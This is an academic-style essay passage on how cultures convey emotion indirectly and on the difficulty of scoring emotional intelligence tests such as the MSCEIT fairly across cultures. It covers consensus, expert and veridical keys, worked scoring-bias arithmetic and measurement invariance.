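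Watanabe and colleagues measured suppression by asking people how far they agreed with two statements, one of which was "I keep my emotions to myself." A man who never says that he is hurt, but lets his wife know by going quiet at dinner, might agree with that. His answer would count as suppression, although his wife knows what he feels. Some of the apparent cultural differences in how much suppression harms people may therefore come from counting indirect expression as suppression.

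### How people convey a feeling without naming it

In indirect expression, people convey a feeling through tone, silence, action or shared context without naming it. The speaker does or says something that would be a little odd if she didn't have the feeling, and relies on the listener to know what she would normally do. The listener notices the difference and uses what he knows about her and the occasion to infer what she probably feels.

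The philosopher Paul Grice described a general form of this reasoning in the 1970s. Listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant. If a remark seems beside the point, they look for a meaning that would make it relevant.

Suppose a woman who lives abroad rings her father to say she can't come home for New Year. He pauses, then says, "I see. Flights are expensive." After a moment he adds, "The neighbours' children are all coming this year." Then he asks whether she is eating properly.

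On a direct reading, he accepts her decision, agrees about the cost, passes on some news and asks about her diet. He has expressed no emotion apart from mild concern.

On an indirect reading, he is disappointed and a little lonely, and doesn't want her to feel guilty. The timing is one clue, because he usually answers at once. He also doesn't say that they will see each other in spring, as a father who was happy with the plan might have. The news about the neighbours has nothing to do with flights, but it makes sense if he is thinking about his own quiet house. His role matters too, because in this family a father doesn't ask a grown daughter to change her plans for his sake. He has always shown affection by asking about food.

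She might reply, "I've been looking at flights in February." She has responded to his disappointment, though neither of them has mentioned it. But she could be wrong that he is disappointed. The pause may have been caused by a poor connection, and he may have mentioned the neighbours' children only as news.

Her reading depends on knowing how her father usually talks. A stranger with a transcript would have only the direct reading, and would be right to be cautious about inferring more. This makes the skill hard to test. If the question leaves out the father's habits, a perceptive test-taker can't know that he is disappointed. If it mentions that he always answers at once and shows love by asking about food, it gives away much of the answer. Researchers face the same problem when they test whether language models can recognise hidden emotion.

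### Tone of voice and unspoken support

Some experiments suggest that people in different cultures pay different amounts of attention to words and tone of voice. For *Word and Voice* (2002), Shinobu Kitayama and Keiko Ishii played words with pleasant or unpleasant meanings to Japanese and American listeners. Sometimes the tone clashed with the meaning, as when a speaker said a pleasant word in a harsh voice. Listeners had to judge either the meaning or the tone and ignore the other. Americans had more trouble ignoring the meaning, and Japanese listeners had more trouble ignoring the tone.

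The difference might have been due to the Japanese language rather than to habits of communication. Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003) therefore tested people in the Philippines who spoke both Tagalog and English. In both languages, tone distracted these listeners more than meaning did, which suggests that the habit doesn't depend on the language they hear. But understanding indirect expression takes more than noticing a harsh voice, and none of the listeners had to work out what a particular person felt and why.

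People can also receive comfort without revealing a problem. Heejung Kim, David Sherman and Shelley Taylor, in *Culture and Social Support* (2008), distinguish explicit support, which people get by talking about a problem or asking for help, from implicit support, which they get from being with others or thinking about them, without mentioning the problem. They argue that Asian Americans ask for help less often because they worry more about burdening others or disturbing the relationship. *Racial/ethnic differences in the associations between social support and cardiovascular morbidity* cites studies in which Asian Americans sought support less than European Americans and found it less useful. It also cites studies in which support helped Asian Americans more when they hadn't asked for it.

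Taylor, Kim, Sherman and a colleague tested the distinction in a 2007 experiment. Before a stressful task, some participants wrote about a group they were close to, and others wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support. Asian Americans had less distress and a smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol after writing about the group, while European Americans did better after writing the letter. Writing about friends is different from spending time with them, so the experiment doesn't show how well unspoken support works in everyday life. But it is evidence against scoring a request for help as the best answer for everyone.

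### When indirectness helps and when it fails

One argument for indirect expression is that it protects face, the public image that people want others to respect. If the father said that he was lonely, he might seem needy, and his daughter might seem neglectful. Because he only mentions the neighbours, he or his daughter can later act as if he was only talking about them.

Indirect expression also leaves the listener free to choose. An open complaint calls for an apology, a refusal or a change of plan, and silence would also be a kind of answer. After a hint, the daughter can offer a visit in February as her own idea. The father may value that offer more because he didn't ask for it.

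In unequal relationships, a hint may be the only safe way to object. A junior nurse who thinks a surgeon has been unfair to her might lose the next good assignment if she complains openly. She can instead become unusually formal, and a considerate surgeon will notice.

Restraint may benefit other people too. In a thesis using data from 49 countries, Yeung (2025) found that expressing negative emotion benefited the individual, after controlling for how much of it the person felt. But people in societies where others expressed a lot of negative emotion tended to be less satisfied with their lives. Hearing many complaints may wear people down, but people may also complain more in societies where there is more to complain about.

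The first argument against indirect expression is that it often fails between strangers. The daughter knows what her father's pause means, but a new doctor who asks how he is coping won't know what he means when he answers that the flights are expensive. Migration, hospital care and online messages bring together people with little shared history. Someone who speaks plainly in these settings may be easier to help, even if plain speaking would be rude at home.

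Indirect expression can also hide serious distress. Someone in the habit of not burdening others may show only faint signs of depression, and friends who respect that habit may not ask questions. Evidence that suppression does less harm to East Asians on average doesn't justify leaving such a person alone, because several studies in Qiu and colleagues' review found harm in both groups.

The third objection is that powerful people benefit when others can only hint. A surgeon can choose to ignore the nurse's formality, and the nurse can't prove that she complained. Where norms discourage anger but excuse it in the powerful, a manager can shout at an employee who has to stay polite. An observer might then mistake the employee's fear for emotional skill.

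In *Differences in Emotion Expression, Suppression, and Cardiovascular Consequences*, Finley, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) studied emotional restraint in 385 Black and White Americans. They used a questionnaire and sensors that measured activity in the muscle that furrows the brow. Black participants reported suppressing their emotions more often, and their brow muscles responded less to unpleasant pictures. Weaker brow responses were associated with higher blood pressure among Black participants but not among White participants.

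The researchers suggest that many Black Americans hide their emotions to cope with racism and avoid dangerous conflicts. A further test found no difference between the groups in how strongly people felt, which counts against the other possible explanation, that a relaxed brow means a picture had little effect. If the researchers are right, restraint may be a sensible response to danger and still harm health. A test that gives people higher scores for staying calm under provocation would credit this skill without accounting for why some people need it more than others.

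None of these arguments shows that direct or indirect expression is better in general. The father's hint works because his daughter can understand it and cares about him. A competent person in any culture needs to judge whether the listener is likely to understand and whether a misunderstanding would matter. That judgement may transfer between communities better than any particular way of hinting, though a newcomer still has to learn what locals will notice.

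### Hall's high-context and low-context cultures

The anthropologist Edward Hall gave the best-known account of such differences in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, people rely on the setting and on what they already know, so they can leave much of the meaning unsaid. In low-context communication, they put most of the meaning into words. Hall contrasted twins who grew up together and need few words with two lawyers in a courtroom. He also applied the distinction to whole cultures, describing Japan as high-context and Germany and the United States as lower-context.

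The experiments on tone of voice fit Hall's description of Japan and the United States. The evidence for ranking countries in general is much weaker. Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles on business and technical communication in 2008 and found that Hall's theory was the most cited in articles on intercultural communication. Researchers had tested few of the claims based on it, and the tests often failed to support them, especially those about directness. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon concluded in 2011 that most of the studies they reviewed had classified countries as high-context or low-context on inadequate evidence.

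People can also be more direct in some settings than in others. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues reported in 2003 that Americans and East Asians differed more in their attention to indirect meaning at work than outside it. An American who wants a colleague to state his objections plainly may still understand what her sister means by staying silent. Hall's example of twins also illustrates this, since twins in Chicago can leave as much unsaid as twins in Kyoto.

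The anger questionnaire results in Kitayama and colleagues' study give reason to be wary of stereotypes. On a scale from 8 to 32, the average score for holding anger in was 14.6 in the United States and 14.4 in Japan. For expressing it, the averages were 12.8 and 12.3. These differences are tiny compared with those between people in the same country. Americans even scored higher than Japanese participants on controlling their temper, although people may have been comparing themselves with the people around them.

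Even a real difference between two countries' averages may have causes other than culture. In one study, Matsumoto found that individual differences in personality entirely accounted for the differences between the United States and Japan in how people manage emotion, though culture may have shaped those personalities.

Hall's contrast is still a useful reminder that a message may depend on something left unsaid, but a test author can't use it to determine the right answer. An author who has read that Japan is a high-context culture might decide that a Japanese character who says "I'm fine" must be upset, and mark down a test-taker who believes her. To know whether she is upset, the author would need to know how she usually talks, who is asking, and what happened that day.

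## Emotional competence and who decides the right answer

If a woman says "I'm fine," one can ask people who know her whether she is upset. A test for thousands of strangers needs another source of right answers. The choice of source bears on two premises. The first is that any scoring key adopts some community's concepts and norms. The second is that emotional competence is skill with the concepts and norms in force around a person. The choice matters for the second premise because a key can give full marks to people who merely repeat what is usual.

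### How an ability test is built

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. Brackett and Salovey (2006), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)*, describe the original version, which has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each area of the ability model. In a perception task, test-takers rate how strongly a photographed face expresses each of five emotions. In a task on using emotion, they imagine feeling shame, for example, and rate how closely the feeling resembles "cold", "blue" and "sweet". For understanding emotion, they might choose the emotion that combines acceptance, joy and warmth. For managing emotion, they read a short story and rate how effective several actions would be.

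*New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* (MacCann and Roberts, 2008) presents two tests based on short scenarios. In one question from the supplement, *Items from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU)*, an irritating neighbour of Eve's moves to another state, and the test-taker chooses whether Eve is most likely to feel regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy.

In the companion Situational Test of Emotion Management, test-takers choose the most effective of four actions. In one item, Clayton comes home after a long time overseas and feels left out because so much has changed. He can wait for things to sort themselves out, tell his family that he feels left out, spend time listening and getting involved again, or reflect that relationships change. Three quarters of the experts chose listening and getting involved, and a sixth chose telling the family.

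The instructions say that the most effective action may not be what the test-taker would do. A high score therefore shows that people know what to do about an emotion, but they may still fail to do it when they are upset.

### Where the right answers come from

In consensus scoring, an answer's mark depends on how many people in a reference group chose it. If 71 per cent of the group saw moderate sadness in a face, a test-taker who gives that answer earns 0.71 of a mark. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, who developed the MSCEIT, originally argued that this was reasonable because emotional expressions and language had evolved, so people in general should recognise the right answers. But if the members of the group learned about emotion in the same place, their agreement may only reflect what people there believe. Brackett and Salovey say that the MSCEIT's reference group had more than 5,000 people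 from various parts of the world, while Shao and colleagues describe it as American. Consensus scoring also gives lower marks to anyone who notices something most people miss.

Experts might know when a popular belief is wrong. For the original MSCEIT, 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotions answered the questions, and test-takers earned marks according to how many experts agreed with them. This made little difference, since Brackett and Salovey report a correlation of 0.91 between people's total scores under expert scoring and under scoring based on the public's answers. Experts and the public may agree because both are right, or because they grew up with the same emotion concepts.

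Experts also disagree, and the format of the question can change their answers. In one item from the emotion management test, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing an equipment malfunction. Experts gave the highest rating to learning more about the equipment when they rated each action separately, but none chose it when they had to pick a single action. Half thought Teo should ignore the accusation, and half thought he should explain that he wasn't at fault.

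A test's correct answers can come from a theory of emotion instead of group judgement. MacCann and Roberts based the emotional understanding test on Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, which predicts seventeen emotions from how people evaluate events. In this theory, relief follows when something unwanted stops, so Eve should feel relieved that her neighbour has gone, and "joy" is wrong even if many people choose it. *New approaches to measuring emotional intelligence*, which describes how both situational tests were built, argues that the meaning of a score is clearer when answers are scored by standards than by group judgement.

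Even if the theory holds everywhere, the test author still has to decide how the person in the story would evaluate the event. Mortillaro and Schlegel give an example from their Geneva test in which John is enjoying a presentation but his neighbour keeps asking him questions. The neighbour gets in his way without meaning harm, and John can deal with it, so the theory predicts irritation. Where people expect to help one another follow a speaker, John might not see the questions as an obstacle, and the theory would then predict a different emotion. The answer key also relies on accurate translation of the emotion words.

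The answer key can also come from the person whose emotion is being judged. In a method developed by the psychologist William Ickes, two people talk, then watch a recording of their conversation and label their own feelings. They watch it again and label each other's feelings, and each is scored on how well these guesses match the other person's own labels. A man whose feelings are unusual for his community is still the authority on them. However, he labels them with concepts he has learned, and he may not know or admit what he felt.

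Barchard and Russell point out in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (2006) that some questions, such as those about emotion vocabulary, aren't about any particular person. Ickes's method is also hard to standardize because each pair has a different conversation.

### When one community outnumbers another

Suppose 80 per cent of a reference group comes from community X and 20 per cent from community Y. A question has two possible answers, B and C. In X, 70 per cent of people choose B and 30 per cent choose C, while in Y the proportions are reversed. Assume that the two communities are equally perceptive and differ only in their norms. The share of the whole group that chooses B is:

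0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The remaining 0.38 choose C. If only the most popular answer earns a mark, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so X averages 0.70 and Y averages 0.30.

If marks are proportional to popularity, B earns 0.62 and C earns 0.38. The averages are then:

X: 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.548

Y: 0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.452

With local keys, each answer's mark is the share of the test-taker's own community that chose it. Both communities then average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

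| Scoring key | Average in X | Average in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer in the whole group | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Marks proportional to popularity in the whole group | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| Marks proportional to popularity in each community | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Proportional scoring narrows the gap from 0.40 to about 0.10. If the reference group had equal numbers from each community, B and C would be equally popular and the gap would disappear. The gap therefore changes with how many people the researchers recruit from each community, even when nobody's skill changes.

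MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) compared five ways of using the whole group's answers in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, and these two were the most promising. Barchard and Russell showed that giving marks only for the most popular answer is biased against smaller groups whose favourite answer differs, and advised against using this method to make decisions about people.

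They had a higher opinion of proportional scoring, which isn't necessarily biased in this way. In one of their examples, a group divides 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent between four answers, and averages 0.344 with its own key. In a second group, 40 per cent choose the first answer and 60 per cent the second. The first group averages 0.35 with the second group's key, slightly more than with its own, even though the two groups favour different answers. It loses marks on its favourite answer but gains more on its second choice.

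This can't happen with only two answers, because a community then always scores lower on average with the key of a community that prefers the other answer than with its own. Barchard and Russell accept that proportional scoring is biased when groups agree strongly among themselves and disagree strongly with each other, but they consider such extreme differences unlikely on most ability tests. But in the worked example, Y loses marks even though almost a third of each community chooses the answer the other prefers.

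Local keys have problems too. Barchard and Russell describe a version that adjusts the scores so that every group has the same average, which assumes that no group knows more about emotion than another. They also warn that an employer may break the law by using ethnicity or sex to score a test. They add that each group needs a reference sample of about 100 people.

Without the adjustment, local keys favour communities whose members agree with one another. If 90 per cent of Y chose C, Y would average 0.82 with its own key, compared with 0.58 for X, but that wouldn't show that people in Y were more perceptive.

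### The MSCEIT in five countries

Researchers can study how often communities favour different answers. Shao and colleagues gave the original MSCEIT to 580 people: 120 each in China, the United States and India, 117 in Argentina and 103 in Japan. Most were managers, business students or candidates for management jobs. The Chinese participants took the test in Mandarin, the Argentinians in Spanish and the others in English.

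The researchers used the items on perceiving, understanding and managing emotion (which they call "regulation"). They made a key for each country from its most common answer to each item, then counted the items on which all five keys agreed. In a second study with new participants, they compared 310 Chinese business students, who were also working executives, with 363 American executives.

| Area | Items | Same answer in all five countries | Same answer in China and the United States |
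|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 42 | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Understanding | 32 | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| Regulation | 24 | 33.3% | 54.2% |

The keys agreed most on perception and least on regulation in both studies. But the difference between understanding and regulation wasn't statistically significant in either study, so it could be due to chance. The pattern also didn't hold in every country. The Japanese key matched the key for all 580 people on 81 per cent of perception items but 91 per cent of understanding items.

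In one test item, a man reports someone for cheating in exams, and his teacher replies that nothing can be done. When asked how the man feels, 66 per cent of Chinese participants chose "enraged" and 68 per cent of Americans chose "disgust". These majorities are close to those in the worked example, so one group could lose many marks if both were scored with a single answer key.

Shao and colleagues suggest that exam results affect people's prospects so much in China that cheating seems to violate other people's rights, which tends to cause anger. They didn't test this explanation, and the Mandarin translation may also have affected the choice.

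In a regulation item, a woman whose life is going well starts to feel self-important and wants to avoid damaging her friendships. One option is to think about everything that could go wrong in future. Three quarters of Chinese participants rated this somewhat or very effective, while 60 per cent of Americans rated it somewhat or very ineffective. Shao and colleagues link the Chinese answers to a habit of considering the bad side of good events and to concern about making others jealous.

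The high agreement on perception may be less impressive than it looks. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) reports on 729 French-speaking Belgians who took the same test. On 43 of the 50 perception items, their most common answer was that the emotion was absent. If the same was true in the five countries, much of the agreement may have been about which emotions a face doesn't show, for example that a smiling person isn't afraid.

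The samples also make the figures for all three areas uncertain. Managers who work in international business may resemble one another more than their compatriots do, so the study may understate the differences between countries. But when opinion is almost evenly divided, small samples can differ by chance in their most popular answer. Differences as large as the one over cheating are hard to explain by chance. David Caruso, who helped create the MSCEIT, also helped write the paper, which recommends considering separate keys for understanding and regulation.

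### Veridical scoring in the MSCEIT 2

Mayer, Caruso and colleagues now reject scoring their test by popularity. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) describes a revised version with veridical scoring, which counts an answer as right if experts judge it to be true on the evidence, however many people choose it.

They find faults in each of the other methods. Consensus might fail to identify people who are especially good at understanding emotion. A person's own report can settle only some questions, and that person may react in unusual ways. A scoring key based on one theory will have critics, and it may mark some answers wrongly because psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly. They also argue that veridical scoring is closer to the method behind established intelligence tests.

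To build the new test, the researchers reviewed the literature on each area of the model, wrote 159 items and compiled scoring manuals of 12 to 22 pages. Eight psychologists used these manuals to give each answer full, partial or no credit, and then discussed their disagreements. In the older expert method, each expert answered alone, and a split vote became a fraction of a mark. In the new method, an expert with good evidence could persuade the others, and the panel could reject an item that had no clear answer. The panel discarded six items, and the researchers later removed others for reasons such as length, difficulty and fairness, leaving 83 that count towards the score.

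Veridical scoring avoids the problem in the worked example, because recruiting more people from X doesn't change the answer key. But the key still depends on where the evidence comes from. If most studies of angry faces used Americans and Europeans, even a careful panel would reach a conclusion about American and European faces. The Hadza, who seldom gave the expected word for a gasp or a wrinkled nose, might still lose marks.

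The panel's agreement is also limited evidence. Four of its members worked in Europe, two in North America, one in Australia and one in Asia, and all were academic psychologists who had read the same manuals. They rejected items on which they disagreed, which made the test clearer to people with their training. Communities not represented on the panel may still disagree about the remaining items.

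In a pilot study, items with short videos of facial expressions were too easy, so the researchers withdrew the partial credit that the panel had given to some answers. This is a normal way to make a test harder, but it wasn't based on new evidence about the answers. The line between right and wrong answers therefore partly reflects the need to spread out the scores.

Mayer and colleagues checked for bias within North America. They gave the test to 2,700 people in the United States and 300 in Canada, compared men with women and four racial and ethnic groups with one another, and removed seven items for fairness. These checks can't show how the test would work in Jakarta or Nairobi. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows much about how well it works outside wealthy Western countries and that other countries will need modified versions. Three of the researchers receive royalties from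 the test, and its publisher paid for the research.

Veridical scoring needs a question with a definite answer. For example, researchers can find out how people in Osaka usually react to a public apology, and an expert who knows the research can correct a popular misconception about their reaction. A question about the best response to an insult has no definite answer until the test item specifies where the insult happens, who is involved and what the insulted person wants. The emotion management items in the MSCEIT 2 specify the emotional outcome to aim for, but whether a joke will calm an angry colleague still depends on where the colleague learned how people use jokes. A veridical key that is accurate for one community can therefore be wrong for another.

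### Conformity and insight

A test may not measure emotional competence even if its local answer key is accurate. Suppose that when somebody's parent dies, colleagues in one office offer a set phrase of sympathy, hand over an envelope of money and never mention the death again.

Tomas does all this perfectly. He learned it by watching other people and has no idea what a bereaved person might feel. He would behave the same way towards a woman who was relieved that her violent father was dead.

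Irena knows the custom as well as Tomas does, and knows that it spares mourners from having to talk about their grief at work. But she notices that Petra, whose mother died in the spring, keeps mentioning her mother to colleagues, who change the subject. Irena decides that the silence is now hurting Petra, and asks Petra what her mother was like.

Defining emotional competence as doing what the norms require seems wrong, because it makes Tomas more competent than Irena, even though she understands Petra and he doesn't. If a test question about a bereaved colleague were scored against the office's most common answer, Tomas would get full marks for the set phrase. Irena would too if she gave the answer that usually helps, but she might lose marks if she was thinking of Petra. The test could detect a newcomer who didn't know the custom, but it couldn't distinguish Irena's understanding from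 Tomas's imitation.

Fiori and colleagues found a similar limitation in the original MSCEIT. The test was better at identifying people with low ability than at separating average people from excellent ones, and on several items the experts' preferred answer wasn't associated with the highest ability. That result casts doubt on the assumption that the experts' answer is always the one a highly skilled person would choose. It doesn't prove that the people who disagreed with the experts had more insight, because the researchers estimated ability from the same test.

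One defence of the premise is that Irena is also following a norm, a more important one about looking after colleagues. She may be, but knowing this norm wouldn't tell her that Petra wanted to talk. She had to notice how Petra differed from other mourners. She also had to know the custom, or she might have mistaken the colleagues' silence for indifference, or asked Petra about her mother the day after the funeral. Skill with norms is therefore part of Irena's competence, provided it includes knowing what a norm is for and when it isn't working.

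Whether someone has a good reason to break a norm also depends on what they are trying to achieve. Fiori and colleagues give the example of someone who hides their anger at a supervisor's criticism. This may work if the aim is to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but not if it is to protect self-esteem and reduce frustration. Two people can understand the situation equally well and choose differently because they care about different things. If the question doesn't state the aim, people who share the priorities of whoever wrote the scoring key will score higher.

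*Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence* (2024) reports that ability scores have inconsistent links with job performance, relationships and well-being, with correlations often around 0.2. Stronger links still wouldn't prove that the tests measure insight, because Tomas's good manners may help him win friends and promotions.

A question about a case in which the usual response doesn't fit would better tell the two apart. If the question mentioned that the dead father had been violent, Irena would wonder whether his daughter was grieving at all, while Tomas would still choose the set phrase. If most people in the office answered as Tomas did, their most common answer would be a poor scoring key for this question. To decide the right answer, the test author would need to know how the daughter felt.

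## What a culturally neutral test could mean

A test of emotional competence could be culturally neutral in any of five senses. Its questions could have no cultural content, or its scoring key could be one that every culture accepts. It could give equally skilled people equal scores whatever group they belong to. It could use a separate key for each community. Or it could measure how well people learn emotional norms that are new to them. A test can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a test that scores Japanese test-takers with a Japanese key doesn't hold them to foreign norms, but its questions may be full of Japanese customs.

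### Questions with no cultural content

Psychologists tried to remove culture from intelligence tests long before anyone tested emotional intelligence. According to Anastasi's *Some Emerging Trends in Psychological Measurement*, some of the earliest attempts were for immigrants arriving in the United States at the start of the twentieth century. Test developers took out whatever seemed to vary between cultures, such as language, reading, time pressure and local knowledge. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, people choose the missing piece of a pattern of abstract shapes.

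The psychologist Raymond Cattell thought that existing intelligence tests relied too much on verbal ability and acquired skills. He built a "culture free" test with seven non-verbal parts and explained the tasks through worked examples. According to *Hebb and Cattell*, he and his colleagues then gave this test and three others to American-born and immigrant children. One of the others, the Arthur Performance Test, turned out to be more culture-free than his own.

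Anastasi reports that people from other cultures often did no better on these tests than on ordinary intelligence tests, and that the scores were worse at predicting success in school and at work. Cattell's test was renamed the "Culture Fair Intelligence Test", and some authors withdrew their earlier claims. Anastasi explains these results by arguing that no test can be free of culture, because culture influences human behaviour.

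Removing the words from a test can even make it more culturally biased. Gonthier (2022) points out in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* that interpreters can translate spoken questions, but nobody translates the conventions of a diagram. In one study, Ugandan students coped with verbal questions about what two things have in common but had great difficulty copying a pattern with coloured blocks. Adults in Ecuador and Indonesia often said their pattern matched the model when it plainly differed. Some people in these studies explained that they considered different colours or shapes interchangeable. *Origins Matter*, on cognitive testing in Parkinson's disease, also found some of the strongest cultural biases on visual tests that need little or no language.

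A matrix puzzle at least follows a rule, so it has the same answer for everyone who understands the task. A question about emotion has to involve something that matters to somebody, such as an insult, a death or a gift. People learn from one another what counts as an insult and what a gift obliges them to do. If a test author removed everything cultural from the scene with the greeting kisses, the question would no longer be about a greeting.

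### A universal vocabulary for feelings

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka proposed removing culture from the descriptions of feelings rather than from the events. "Anger" and "sadness" are English words, so a researcher who describes everyone's emotions with them is using English categories. In *Defining emotion concepts* (1992), she argued that researchers can define these concepts with simple words, such as "good", "bad", "want" and "happen", whose meanings exist in every language. She and her colleagues now list about 65 such words.

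*Something bad can now happen to me here* (Vanhatalo, Tissari and colleagues, 2019) gives several of the definitions. Someone who is afraid thinks that something bad can happen to them here and now, doesn't want this, and wants to do something because of it. Someone who feels *amae*, a Japanese emotion with no English name, thinks that another person can and wants to do good things for them, and that nothing bad can happen while they are together. A test author could treat the greeting scene in the same way by asking whether the person thinks, "People here can think something bad about me," instead of offering "embarrassment" or *hazukashisa*.

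Vanhatalo and colleagues asked Finnish speakers to match definitions of seven emotions to Finnish words. People could choose several words or suggest their own. They made the expected match 93 per cent of the time for love but only 51 per cent for sadness. A linguist had written the definition of love for the Finnish word, while the researchers had translated the other six from English, so the result for love is little evidence of whether definitions still work after translation. Love may also have been easier to pick out because most of the other emotions were unpleasant.

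Critics doubt that the vocabulary is universal. Wierzbicka proposed in a 1999 book, summarised in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Emotions*, that all languages have a word for "feel" and can describe feelings as good or bad. But van Driem (2004), in *Meaning and universal grammar*, says Nepali has no word that means the same as English "feel". The nearest verbs are about touching, and speakers describe feelings with an impersonal construction in which something makes itself felt. Wierzbicka's side replies that words need to match in only one of their senses. Van Driem thinks this makes the theory too easy to confirm, because a translator can nearly always find some phrase that will do. Riemer, in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, also rejects the requirement that a definition be simpler than the word it defines.

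A test author needs only a Nepali phrase that works in the question, even if "feel" isn't the universal concept Wierzbicka claims it is. The greater difficulty is that a shared vocabulary only makes the question clear. Arabic and Japanese speakers could understand "feel something bad" in the same way and still disagree about whether people feel it during the kisses. The simple wording might show the source of their disagreement, such as what the relatives will think of someone who blushes, but the author still wouldn't know which answer to mark as right.

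### One scoring key for every culture

A test author can also keep the ordinary wording and look for questions on which cultures agree. In *Developing an international scoring system for a consensus-based social cognition measure* (2017), Hellemann and colleagues did this for the part of the MSCEIT on managing emotions, which researchers use in studies of schizophrenia. They compared answers from samples in different countries, using translations into six languages, and dropped items that people answered differently from country to country. The new scoring produced smaller discrepancies between regions than the original, partly because removing the items that differ is bound to reduce the differences. More usefully, the new scores were comparable to scores based on local norms.

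Shao and colleagues' five-country results suggest how removing items on which countries disagree can change a whole test. The most common answer was the same in all five countries on 55 of the 98 items. If a test developer kept only those 55, the share of items on perceiving emotions would rise from 43 to 55 per cent, and the share on regulating them would fall from 24 to 15 per cent. People would still call it a test of emotional intelligence, but much less of it would be about what to do with a feeling.

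Adding more countries can shorten the list but not lengthen it. In Shao and colleagues' separate comparison of China and the United States, the two countries agreed on 74 of the same 98 items. Nobody knows how many of the 55 would remain if Nigeria or Peru were added.

Whether the remaining items are enough depends on what the test is for. A researcher studying schizophrenia wants to detect people who have lost ordinary social understanding, and items that most adults everywhere answer alike may do that well. A company choosing a mediator from a group of perceptive candidates needs to know who can calm a particular kind of quarrel, and the items that test this are the most likely to have been removed. Anastasi saw the same problem in intelligence testing, where test developers who kept to abilities common to many cultures often ended up with content that had little to do with what they wanted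 to predict.

Pruning also assumes that the differences come from culture, not skill. If people in one country were better at settling quarrels, they would answer the questions about quarrels differently, and pruning those questions would remove the evidence of their skill.

The extreme case is a test that scores only valence, the most widely shared distinction between emotions. Test-takers would look at a face or read a story and say whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. Vanhatalo and colleagues note that the definitions of anger, disgust, fear and sadness all include feeling something bad, so the test would treat all four as the same answer. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened will explain the injection, while one who thinks he is angry may call security, but both would get the same mark. The patients with semantic dementia who sorted faces into pleasant, unpleasant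 and neutral piles might do nearly as well on this test as healthy people. The answers about the greeting kisses showed that even this test wouldn't have an answer key that every culture accepted.

### Equal measurement across groups

Statisticians don't require that cultures agree on the answers or that groups have the same average score. They ask for measurement invariance, so that equal ability brings equal expected scores in every group. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes in heterogeneous refugee samples* sets out the usual model. For one person's score on one item, it is:

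x = τ + λη + ε

Here *x* is the score and η (eta) is the person's ability. The loading, λ (lambda), is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, which usually means average in some reference group. The error, ε (epsilon), covers everything else, such as a lucky guess. If an item has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2, a person one unit above zero should score about 7.

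Researchers usually check three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural invariance** requires the same items to reflect the same abilities in every group. It fails if questions about hiding anger go with managing emotion in one country but form a separate skill in another.
- **Metric invariance** also requires equal loadings. It fails if an item separates skilled people from unskilled ones well in Boston and poorly in Jakarta.
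- **Scalar invariance** also requires equal intercepts. It fails if people in one group get extra points on an item at the same level of ability.

Many researchers require scalar invariance before they compare the average abilities of two groups. A test that meets this standard may still be culturally biased, because all three checks can miss one kind of bias.

Suppose that people in communities X and Y are equally able, but that the test favours Y on every item by an amount proportional to the item's loading. If *c* is the size of the bias, a score in Y is:

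x = (τ + cλ) + λη + ε

The same equation can be written as:

x = τ + λ(η + c) + ε

This second form describes a fair test taken by people whose ability is higher by *c*. Since the two forms are equal, they predict the same scores, so no amount of data from the test can show which description is true. The table gives an example with *c* = 0.5.

| Item | Loading | Average score in X | Average score in Y |
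|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a feeling | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Predicting a reaction | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Choosing a response | 0.4 | 6 | 6.2 |

Y's people may have half a unit more ability, or the two communities may be equally able and the test may give Y an undeserved 1, 0.5 and 0.2 points on the three items. The standard checks treat a difference with this pattern as a difference in ability, so a researcher who ran them would find equal intercepts and conclude that Y was more able.

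Such a bias could easily arise in a test of emotion. If the test's writers come from Y, they will probably write questions using Y's emotion concepts. The items that depend most on those concepts will tend to have the highest loadings and also give people from Y the biggest advantage. Even a bias only roughly proportional to the loadings can do harm, because it would leave only small traces. Problems with the testing procedure can also affect many items at once. *What cultural values determine student self-efficacy* calls these method bias and gives the example of misunderstandings between testers and test-takers from different cultures.

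The problem also arises when answers are simply right or wrong. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, imagine five items on which one group's advantage over another of equal ability is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. Only the last two items are biased. To compare the groups, a researcher needs an anchor, an item she trusts to be fair. If she picks the fifth by mistake, the first three appear biased against the group by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is. This account fits the answers as well as the true one.

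One remedy is to choose the account with the least total bias. This gives the right result in Wallin and Huang's example because three of the five items are fair, but it would give the wrong result if most items favoured the same group. For tests of emotion, the assumption that most items are fair is itself disputed, because those who doubt that a test can be neutral argue that any scoring key relies on some community's concepts.

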